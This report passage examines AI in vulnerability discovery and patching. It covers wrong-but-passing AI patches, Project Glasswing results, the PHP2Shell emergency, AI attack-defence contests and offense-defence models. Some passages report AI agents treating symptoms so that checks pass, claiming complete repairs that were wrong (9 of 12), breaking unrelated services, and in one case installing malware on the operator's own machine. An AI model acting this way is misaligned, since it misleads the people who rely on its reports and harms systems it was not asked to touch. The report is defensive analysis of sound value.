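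### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

A patch is harder to check than an exploit because it has to stop every input that could trigger the flaw without breaking anything else the program does. An automatic check can try only some of those inputs. It usually rebuilds the program, runs the project's own tests, and confirms that the input that caused the original crash no longer crashes the program.

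A patch can pass all of this and still be wrong. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler, which translates programs into simpler instructions, had a mistake that made it hand over a function's arguments in the wrong form. This caused a crash later, when mruby carried out the instructions. The project's developers corrected the compiler, but an AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped that crash but left the compiler's mistake in place, so similar operations could still crash, and others could run on the wrong data without warning.

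Crash reports make this error more likely because they list the functions that were running when the program crashed. On 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the flaw elsewhere, 64% of one leading agent's patches changed a function on that list and still passed the usual check.

Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws planted for the final. Over three runs, 53 of its patches passed the automatic checks, but experts who read them found that 20 (38%) were wrong. A simpler agent got 26 of 57 (46%) wrong. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better in the contest, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems had usually tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or asked a language model to criticise the patch. The language models for the Claude Code test cost about $120, and reading the patches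 took a person-week.

In February 2026, ten combinations of newer models and coding tools tried to fix the same 63 flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination correctly fixed about 45, up from 33 for Claude Code the year before. The team read all 630 patches and found that, among those that passed the automatic checks, about 20% of the best combination's patches were wrong, compared with about 40% of the weakest's. The most common fault was changing what the program normally did. Another was treating the symptom, for example by making a storage area bigger when the real mistake was in calculating how much to store.

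The team also tried producing several patches for each flaw and having a model choose among them. This matched or beat the best single agent, probably because a clumsy patch is easier to recognise next to a clean one. Adding more than about three candidates did not reliably help.

Shen and colleagues' own test is harder. They selected 213 flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions in the crash report, moved them into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code. They did this partly because, on an older set of tasks, a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published ones, so the agents may have been remembering them. Of the 11 agents they tested, these are the results for the best three:

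| Check | Share of patches that pass |
|---|---|
| The original crash stops | over 97% |
| Related crashing inputs also fail to crash the program | 75–82% |
| The program also behaves correctly on harmless inputs | about half |

The flaws were chosen to expose shallow repairs, so half is probably too pessimistic for an average flaw. But all the agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Success also levelled off well before the agents reached five times the normal budget, so more computing did not make up for failing to understand a flaw's cause.

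Insight can also let a system fix several flaws with one patch. In the networking program shadowsocks, the organisers had planted the same mistake in five places. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five, including places where they had not managed to trigger a crash.

### How realistic the planted flaws were

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, discusses the flaws planted in curl for the challenge. Several were in support for invented protocols that the organisers had added, and three were almost the same mistake. The developer calls the flaws fairly straightforward and suspects that many current tools would find them, but had not looked much at the other projects and allows that their flaws may have been harder.

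Planted flaws like these can make a system look better than it is. Code just added for a contest may stand out, while a natural flaw may have survived years of review because it looks reasonable. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how many natural flaws the same systems would find. The curl developer thought the bigger difficulty might have been sorting the planted flaws from everything else the tools reported. One commercial tool had recently reported over 600 possible problems in curl.

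After the contest, the teams had to change their systems to find natural flaws and write reports that people could read. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for the finalists to use their systems on important software. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability. These discoveries are better evidence than the contest that the systems are useful, though nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

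All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines set up for the contest. The researchers built a common platform that runs on an ordinary computer, moved the winning system to it and found ten new bugs in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, adopted the platform in April 2026.

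### What maintainers did with the results

A flood of AI-written bug reports had already led curl to close its bug bounty, as Chin and colleagues describe, and FFmpeg's maintainers had criticised Google for sending valid reports without fixes. Outside engineers therefore reproduced each flaw from the final before anybody contacted the affected project. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, says the foundation will keep people between the systems and the maintainers, partly because so many patches that pass automatic checks are wrong.

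Maintainers confirmed most of the flaws that two of the teams found. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain's system later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36. Team Atlanta found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine of these vulnerabilities and confirmed another eight. Some of the rest may also have been real, since maintainers may not have reviewed them yet.

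Some projects fixed flaws from the final before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was because the teams had already given the projects new fuzzing harnesses, which found the same flaws. A good harness remains useful after the contest, and it lets a project find flaws without having to trust anyone's report.

By June 2026, Trail of Bits was using newer models to help maintainers directly. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that the company sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects in the first week. The company had cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for this work, so it was not relying on automation alone.

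Organisations that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Tyler Nighswander, who had worked on Mayhem and now works at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. But Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations. Some thought their own staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

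## The 2026 surge in discovered vulnerabilities and the race to patch

A system in the AI Cyber Challenge had done its job once it submitted a correct patch, but outside a contest, a patch protects a computer only after it is installed. Someone has to check that the reported flaw is real and write a fix, the software's maintainers have to release it, and users have to install it. Until they do, an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it. In 2026, AI made discovery much faster, but most of the later steps still depended on people.

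### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Several organisations were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

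Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a record of what happened to the results. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined this record for the security company VulnCheck when the project was nearly five months old. The table compares his figures with those for May, when the counts of reports and fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group:

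| | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Fixes on record | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Both later figures for fixes come from Anthropic. Its list of individual findings shows 202, while its summary page gives 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes the details, and most of that time was still left. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. Finally, Anthropic's reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do. By the time of Garrity's count, the 90-day period no longer explained much. Even if all 421 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of those.

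Most findings had not reached a maintainer. Before sending a report, Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduces the flaw, reassesses how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists. Between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 950 more findings in a little over three months. At that pace, the remaining 23,600 would take around seven years to report. Anthropic could hire more reviewers or skip minor findings, but some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly because they need time to write patches.

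In 18 cases, maintainers had already fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic reported it. This shows that other people can find the same flaws before Anthropic reports them, and some of those people may be attackers.

Maintainers took two weeks on average to write a fix for a serious flaw, according to Anthropic's May update. The average in 2021 was 52 days, but the newer figure was calculated so early that it leaves out the slow cases. If maintainers fix ten flaws in two weeks and leave ninety for later, the average stays at two weeks until the first of the ninety is patched.

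Companies that search their own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is mainly that these companies are fixing their own code. They don't have to convince a stranger that a flaw exists or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it. We don't know how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many of the patches were correct, and experts have found that many AI-written patches that pass automatic checks are wrong. Still, the total is some evidence that much of the delay in open source comes from passing work between people.

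In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier was suspicious of the May figures. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and he objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. But outsiders then have to rely on Anthropic's totals, which Garrity's comparison shows don't always agree.

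### How large the surge is

*AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comment from X claiming that people had found 3% of all "critical" software security bugs in recorded history in the previous month. Neither the commenter nor Schneier names a dataset, so the figure is unconfirmed.

The comment also predicts about 100,000 new bugs in the year, adding 26% to the all-time total, which implies an earlier total of about 385,000. That is an average increase of 2.2% a month. If these numbers are right, 3% in one month is high but not far above the year's average. The comparison is rough, because the 3% covers only critical bugs and the 26% covers all of them.

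A count of critical bugs also depends on who rates them. Garrity looked at Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If other AI tools overrate severity in the same way and their ratings go straight into a database, the number of critical bugs will grow faster than the danger. The number of discoveries is also a poor guide to the number of attacks, because attackers never use most flaws.

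AI-found flaws may still be more dangerous than average. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported that an analysis Google published in September found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run a program of their choice on somebody else's computer over a network. AI may be particularly good at finding such flaws, or the people using it may be looking for the most valuable ones. In either case, a queue of unfixed AI findings would probably contain more of these flaws than an equally long queue from other sources.

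### The people who read the reports

A maintainer who receives a report has to work out whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, whether somebody has already reported it, and whether the project promised to protect against that kind of flaw. According to Garrity, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was real.

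That seems to contradict Anthropic's figures. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. Five reports are a very small sample, but there is also reason to expect a higher share of false reports for a program like curl, which many people have already searched for flaws. Suppose an AI raises three false alarms in every program it reads. If a program has 30 real flaws that the AI can find, 9% of its reports will be false. If there is only one, 75% will be false. As maintainers fix more flaws, they will therefore tend to read more false reports for each real flaw that remains.

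Garrity doubts Anthropic's later figure of 91.4% real findings because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports, more than the 202 its list showed as fixed. This is weaker evidence than it seems because withdrawals should come before patches, which take much longer to write and release. The 245 are also just under 10% of all Anthropic's reports, close to the share of false alarms Anthropic would expect. But 2,096 reports were still waiting for an outcome, and some of those may also turn out to be mistaken.

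PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is a clear example of the shortage of people. Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) reports that the only full-time employee of the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, is its executive director, Elizabeth Barron. EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026) adds that the foundation has 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Proposed changes to PHP had nearly doubled in a year without a similar increase in contributors, and Barron said that assessing them still takes human judgement.

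The PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a grant in May to set up a security team. But a new reviewer needs time to learn a large, old program, and five months later the foundation faced the biggest security emergency in PHP's history.

### The PHP emergency

In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP that looked worrying but nobody could exploit. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs therefore stayed unfixed. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. Ferreira (2026) confirms in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's maintainers had known of the problem.

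Nobody could be sure that the bugs were harmless, though leaving them unfixed may have seemed sensible when maintainers already had more bug reports than they could handle. Maintainers now face the same uncertainty about far more bugs. Mythos Preview rated about 16,800 of its open-source findings in May as medium or low severity, and a better model may find a way to exploit some of those too.

After Calif reported its exploits, the PHP Foundation and others spent months preparing in secret. They planned to get the fix to the largest web hosts first, so that much of the internet would be safe before attackers could study the patch. The plan mostly worked, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first observed attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. PHP2Shell is the name for the two flaws together. Whittaker thinks that a few highly skilled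 attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

On 20 October, technical details leaked and PHP warned its users to prepare for an urgent update, which it released the next day. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that nearly 70% of all websites needed the update. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) describes how several governments, and companies such as Nintendo, took sites offline while they waited for the update. Switching a site off is one of the few defences that work without a patch, but it causes the kind of outage an attacker might have wanted.

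Some defenders found a quicker stopgap. CrowdSec, a company that sells protection for websites, wrote a filter that blocks requests resembling an attack on the flaws. According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), the filter was ready 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's fix and blocked its first request 24 minutes later. A filter is faster to install than a patch because it leaves the website's software unchanged. But it blocks only the kinds of attack its developers anticipated, so the site still needs the patch.

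Greig wrote that with AI, most attackers could produce a working exploit in under an hour. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one research laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries by the morning of 26 October. Attackers were using many tools that AI had helped them write. Yet on that day there was no public report of a break-in at a real organisation. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets" at the flaws without producing reliable mass attacks.

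Most of this activity appears to have been shallow, according to CrowdSec's data. Of the 1,187 internet addresses that attacked its users in five days, half sent only one request, though the known methods needed several. The largest wave, 405 addresses in five hours, came mainly from machines that had recently been attacking a different flaw. Whoever controlled them used them against PHP for a morning and then gave up. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, but very few were genuine and none worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation.

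Calif had a working exploit, so exploiting the flaw was possible. By 25 October, Trail of Bits apparently had one too, and its chief executive said it worked on normal production systems. Neither company published its exploit. The PHP case is therefore unusually good evidence that a very large number of quick attempts can fail where a few skilled people succeed. It also shows that defenders gain time when a flaw is hard to exploit, since many had several days to install the fix. They had less time with an earlier web flaw, and the number of addresses attacking it grew 27-fold between its second and sixth day.

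The evidence of actual break-ins remained confusing. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks, but these were on decoy systems he had made easy to exploit. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Unit 42 linked an intrusion at a European government agency to the flaws and then withdrew the claim. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws and gave government agencies three days to act. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls. Most victims probably have no security team examining their website, so many break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

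### Systems that stay unpatched

Some hosts got the fix early, but Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify told Greig that roughly half of all PHP websites run versions too old to receive it. If 70% of websites use PHP, that is about a third of all websites. Some owners of these sites can get a patched version from the supplier of their operating system, and others can use a filter. For the rest, the patch gap will last until somebody upgrades or closes the site. Jardim said that usually nobody is watching a site that has gone years without an update.

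Company size also matters. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that very large organisations were patching immediately because they have teams for it. He expected small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most because they lack a security budget. This is one consultant's impression, but releasing patches sooner would not give those businesses a security budget.

Many devices contain PHP without their owners knowing. The security analyst Sanabria cites a 12-year-old home router and the storage boxes that offices use for shared files. He considers them low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them, and would patch public websites first. His approach seems right for a single emergency. But an attacker who has entered a company's network through a stolen password can reach the devices inside it, and a router that old may never get another update.

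Equipment makers add another stage to patching a flaw in PHP, because they have to find out which of their products contain the faulty version, build the fix into each one and send it to customers. On 26 October, five days after PHP's release, Cisco had identified several vulnerable products and was still investigating others, including its industrial wireless software. Oracle was also still adding products to its list. A factory that uses such equipment can't begin to patch until the supplier finishes this work, and may then have to wait for a planned shutdown. Even a very fast operator can therefore be late, though these examples don't show how long industrial operators take on average.

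AI could help with parts of this, such as finding forgotten PHP servers or testing whether an update breaks a website. Anthropic advises companies to test and install patches faster. It also recommends measures that work without a patch, such as a second login check and secure default settings. These protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they are useful however long the queue becomes.

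### Will the flaws run out?

Some people think the surge will end with attackers running short of flaws. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days. A program contains a finite number of flaws, most of which were there before AI could look for them. Each fix removes one, and developers can have AI check new code before they release it. One of Schneier's readers made a similar point about the 3% claim, arguing that people were closing old holes faster than ever. The reader too readily equated finding flaws with fixing them, as Glasswing's record shows, but defenders who do both can make real progress.

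Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla controls the browser's code and distributes its own updates, so it avoids most of the delays that affect PHP.

The same example also gives some support to the opposite view. Mozilla had searched Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 and found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. Anyone who concluded from that search that few flaws remained would have been badly wrong. Years of fuzzing sometimes led people to the same mistake. Two searches with different models are not enough to show whether the next model will find hundreds more vulnerabilities in Firefox or very few.

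There is a way to estimate how many flaws are left, which biologists use for counting animals. Suppose two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the total is about:

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two searches find 100 flaws each, the estimated total is 200 if they have 50 in common, and 5,000 if they have only two in common. There is some overlap in practice, since several organisations share the credit for finding the PHP flaws and maintainers had already fixed 18 of Anthropic's findings. This doesn't mean that few flaws remain, because all searchers tend to find the easy flaws, and similar AI models probably miss the same hard ones. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

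People who expect attackers to still have plenty of flaws to exploit also point to new code. Suppose programmers add *a* flaws to a program each year, and defenders fix a fraction *f* of the flaws present at the start of the year. The number of flaws then settles at *a*/*f*, where additions and fixes balance. With 100 new flaws a year, fixing 10% leaves 1,000 in the program, and fixing 50% leaves 200. Even if defenders fixed every old flaw each year, the 100 new ones would remain. To get below 100, defenders would have to search more often or prevent flaws from entering the program.

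Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use models like Mythos Preview to catch bugs before release. It is too early to know how well this will work. Proposed changes to PHP have nearly doubled, which suggests that developers will have much more new code to check, although some of those changes may be security fixes.

One flaw can also lead to another, as happened with PHP. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related vulnerability on 23 November, a month after the emergency release. Administrators who had spent October finding and updating every copy of PHP then had to deal with another flaw.

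The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the number of flaws in the newest version of a program can fall while the number on computers in use stays high. The optimistic view is more convincing for Firefox and for large online services, whose makers can search the code with the best models and install the fixes themselves. It is much less convincing for old websites, cheap devices and factories. The surge could make things worse for them for a while, because every published fix gives attackers a hint about a flaw that these systems still have. For example, someone who never updates Firefox gets no protection from Mozilla's 271 fixes, which also show attackers where to look for flaws in older versions.

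## What happens when attack and defence both speed up

In the PHP emergency, attackers and defenders both used AI, but many of the defenders' steps still had to wait for people. Attack-defence contests, in which each side has to protect working systems while somebody else tries to break in, remove most of that waiting because AI agents can do all of the work. These contests last only hours or days, so researchers use mathematical models to study what happens when both sides keep getting faster for years.

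### Two agents per team

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches, each 15 minutes long, between two teams of AI agents on a Hack The Box platform. Both teams received identical machines with security flaws. On each team, one agent defended the team's machine while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had an advantage in speed or insight.

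With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence:

| Result | Successes, of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept every attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders fixed flaws significantly more often than attackers got in, but the difference was no longer significant under stricter definitions of success, which also required defenders to keep their services running. Defenders often broke something while making a repair, for example by changing remote login settings unrelated to the flaw. Balassone and colleagues conclude that these results challenge the idea that AI favours attackers.

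The evidence that the two sides are equal is weak, though. With so few matches, the attackers' true success rate could be anywhere from 14 percentage points below the defenders' 23.9% measure to 22 points above it. Although only 15.2% of defenders met the strictest standard, attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, including 16 on which the defender had fixed nothing.

The individual match results also give reason to doubt that the repairs helped. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had fixed something, and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had not. Some repairs probably came too late or fixed a flaw that the attacker wasn't using. The repairs may still have helped, if machines with obvious flaws were easier both to repair and to attack.

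The set-up favoured defenders in some ways. They had an administrator's login to their own machine, while attackers started with only the other machine's address. Fifteen minutes is also short for an attack with several steps. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and some of the other researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the test, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt that software.

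### 466 matches between different models

A larger study, CyberArena, compared 12 combinations of AI models and agent software. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, reports the results of 466 valid matches. Each match had three 20-minute rounds. The platform planted new flags in both teams' systems at the start of each round, but repairs from earlier rounds stayed in place. Capturing flags, protecting flags and keeping services working each counted for a third of the score. A team could not just block all traffic, because automatic checks tested whether its services still worked normally.

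GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 with 68.5. The other nine scored between 56.3 and 67.1.

Attacks that worked reliably on undefended targets often failed in the matches. Sol, GLM-5.3 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 had all solved the same 30 puzzles when nobody was defending. By the third round of the matches, they captured those puzzles' flags only 52%, 35% and 37% of the time, respectively. Opponents' repairs explain some of this drop. But the agents also had to defend their own systems and had only 20 minutes per round, so they would probably have captured fewer flags even against a passive opponent.

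Sol repaired its own systems fastest, with a median time to first repair of 2.3 minutes in the opening round, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other models. In one match, Sol captured Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and repaired the same flaw in its own system half a minute later. It then tested the repair with its own exploit and fixed a similar flaw. Opus 4.8 had independently found the flaw and two variants of it, so it may have understood the problem better than Sol did. But it waited to install all three fixes together at 18.9 minutes, long after losing its flag.

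But speed doesn't fully explain the ranking. Claude Opus 5 was slower than Sol to make its first repair, yet it won 86% of its matches, while Sol won 83%. Against Sol, Opus 5 won three matches, lost two and drew three. Across all the models, skill at attack and defence were closely correlated, at 0.85. This suggests that a better model will usually help whichever side gets it, and that withholding it from defenders would weaken them considerably.

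Skill in attack and skill in defence go together partly because an exploit can be used to test whether a repair works. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe matches in which an attacking and a defending agent shared a map of possible attack routes, with advice based on game theory, the mathematics of choosing a strategy against an opponent. These pairs beat pairs with separate maps 3.7 to 1. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Balassone and colleagues', found that guiding only the attacker could not make up for an unguided defence.

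### When the attacker can read the repair

CyberArena's designers had checked that every flaw had a working fix, an assurance real defenders don't have. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on five pieces of software whose flaws had no published exploits or fixes. The systems scored higher on repair than on attack for two of the five and lower for the other three, including two where they scored zero on repair.

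They also tested three systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex is the only model that did better at repair than at attack, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made three more repairs, so GPT-5.3-Codex isn't necessarily the best choice for a defender. GPT-5.5 looks more favourable to attackers only because it was so much better at attacking. Comparing a model's two scores is therefore a poor way to judge how useful it would be to either side.

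In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the five unpublished targets, and an attacker then tried to defeat each repair. The attacker could read the new code, as real attackers can when they study a patch. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds.

That result is less bad for defenders than it sounds. The attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program, and Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what happened to the repair. In one of those, the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. Each round also continued from the previous one, so a single flaw that Sol couldn't fix may have caused many defeats.

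Other tests give a better idea of how often a partial repair leaves a way in. After a defender stopped the original exploit, a different one still worked in 92 of 524 cases (18%). Some of these repairs were unfinished, but the AI systems were also poor judges of when they had finished. Of their 12 claims of a complete repair, 9 were wrong.

Sol's excellent defence in CyberArena is compatible with its poor record here. A fast defender does well when it can recognise the flaw and fix it properly. Otherwise, more speed will mostly produce more bad repairs.

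### Defending a whole network

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend a computer network against professional hackers. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star, reports that Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents in the April 2026 final. The agents worked mostly on their own and came seventh of 11, against ten teams of eight students.

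The attackers had AI too. Two of the professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, used Claude Code against Anthropic's team. While Cowen was out buying lunch, one of his agents detected that a team had installed new software. The agent looked up the default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. Defenders facing attackers like this have very little time to correct even a simple mistake.

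Speed also caused problems for the attackers. Another professional, Dan Borges, had an agent that began installing malware on his own computer to see what the malware did. Cowen and Anderson gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for mistakes, so the attack still depended on human insight. Different professionals attacked the student teams, so seventh place is only a rough measure of how the agents compare with students.

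Claude had entered two earlier rounds of the competition in 2025. It came tenth of 28 in a regional qualifier, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. It came sixth of nine in the regional final, where only the students had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras. Anthropic reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services.

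Claude failed to get into one server because it played an aquarium animation whenever somebody logged in. The fish, drawn in text, filled Claude's working memory. Claude then summarised what it had seen for a fresh copy of itself, which forgot that it was trying to log in. A person would have ignored the animation, but running Claude faster would only have made it fail in the same way sooner.

AI defenders did better in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which added them to simulated networks. AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time without defenders and 0 to 55% with them. In one scenario, a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers detected the intruder in about 20 minutes, while a leading model took about two hours. Some parts of defence may therefore not need the biggest model.

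The defenders depended heavily on monitoring. Every time an attacker moved from one machine to another, it used login details, which can make an intruder look like an employee. Even a fast defender can't react to a suspicious login if it isn't recording logins. Nobody was monitoring AISI's Zero Energy range, so the Astra models' success there is weak evidence of how they would do against defenders like these.

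### A finite supply of flaws

The contests compare attackers and defenders at one level of ability. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled how the balance changes as both sides invest more, for ground invasions and for attacks through software flaws the defender has not found. In both cases, further investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

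*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives two reasons for the result in software. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can eventually find nearly all of them.

Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side has a chance q of finding any particular one. The two searches are independent, and the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. For the attacker to be able to use a flaw, the attacker must find it and the defender must miss it. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore:

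10 × q × (1 − q)

This is 0.1 when q is 1%, rises to 2.5 when q is 50%, and falls back to 0.1 when q is 99%, because greater speed mainly helps the attacker find something at first but later mainly helps the defender find what is left.

The same example can also cover a faster attacker or cases where some fixes never reach the target. In the table, an attacker ten times faster than the defender makes ten independent searches for each one the defender makes, so its chance of finding a flaw is 1 − (1 − q)^10.

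| Defender's chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws, equal speed | Usable flaws, attacker ten times faster | Usable flaws, equal speed but one fix in ten not installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A tenfold lead in speed helps an attacker a lot when the defender has found few of the flaws, but hardly at all when the defender has found 99% of them. Failing to install fixes makes little difference while most flaws are undiscovered, but once both sides can find nearly all of them, it gives the attacker eleven times as many usable flaws. As discovery gets faster, defenders therefore gain more from installing fixes and less from speeding up their search.

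A defender whose AI has less insight than the attacker's is at a lasting disadvantage. If two of the ten flaws are of a kind the defender's AI never recognises, an attacker with a better model can keep using both, no matter how fast the defender's AI works. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic outcome depends on the defender being able to find every flaw eventually.

The example also assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first can then fix most of what the attacker would have found. But an attacker using a different model might find flaws that the defender's model consistently misses.

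The defender's late advantage may also take a very long time to arrive. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, each tenfold increase in testing revealed roughly the same number of new flaws. If that pattern continued indefinitely and both sides became ten times faster, the expected number of usable flaws would stay the same. The defender would find many of the flaws that had previously given the attacker a chance, but the attacker would now be fast enough to find some rarer ones by luck. The pattern must end eventually, but for most software nobody knows how much more testing that would take.

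### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, are more hopeful about how quickly flaws run out. They found that both people and computers discover flaws at a rate that starts high and then falls, and they model this with only two numbers, the initial rate and how quickly it declines. They conclude that fast testing could find most or all of the flaws, perhaps before the software is released.

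Suppose a search finds ten flaws in its first week and 20% fewer each week after that. It will eventually find 50 flaws, about 45 of them in the first ten weeks. A system working a hundred times faster would find those 45 in 17 hours, so a developer could run it before every release. Attackers who used the same method afterwards would find very little.

The conclusion depends on how quickly the rate of discovery falls. If it fell more slowly, in proportion to one divided by the time spent searching, the total found would never level off. A better method can also start a new run of discoveries, as Mozilla's switch to a stronger model did for Firefox.

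*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a shift from "sparse" to "dense" discovery of flaws. Searching for flaws has always taken a lot of skilled work, so attackers and defenders have each found only a small sample of the many that exist. The essay argues that AI will let both sides search much more thoroughly, which should favour defenders in the long run. It predicts a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 because many users are slow to install patches.

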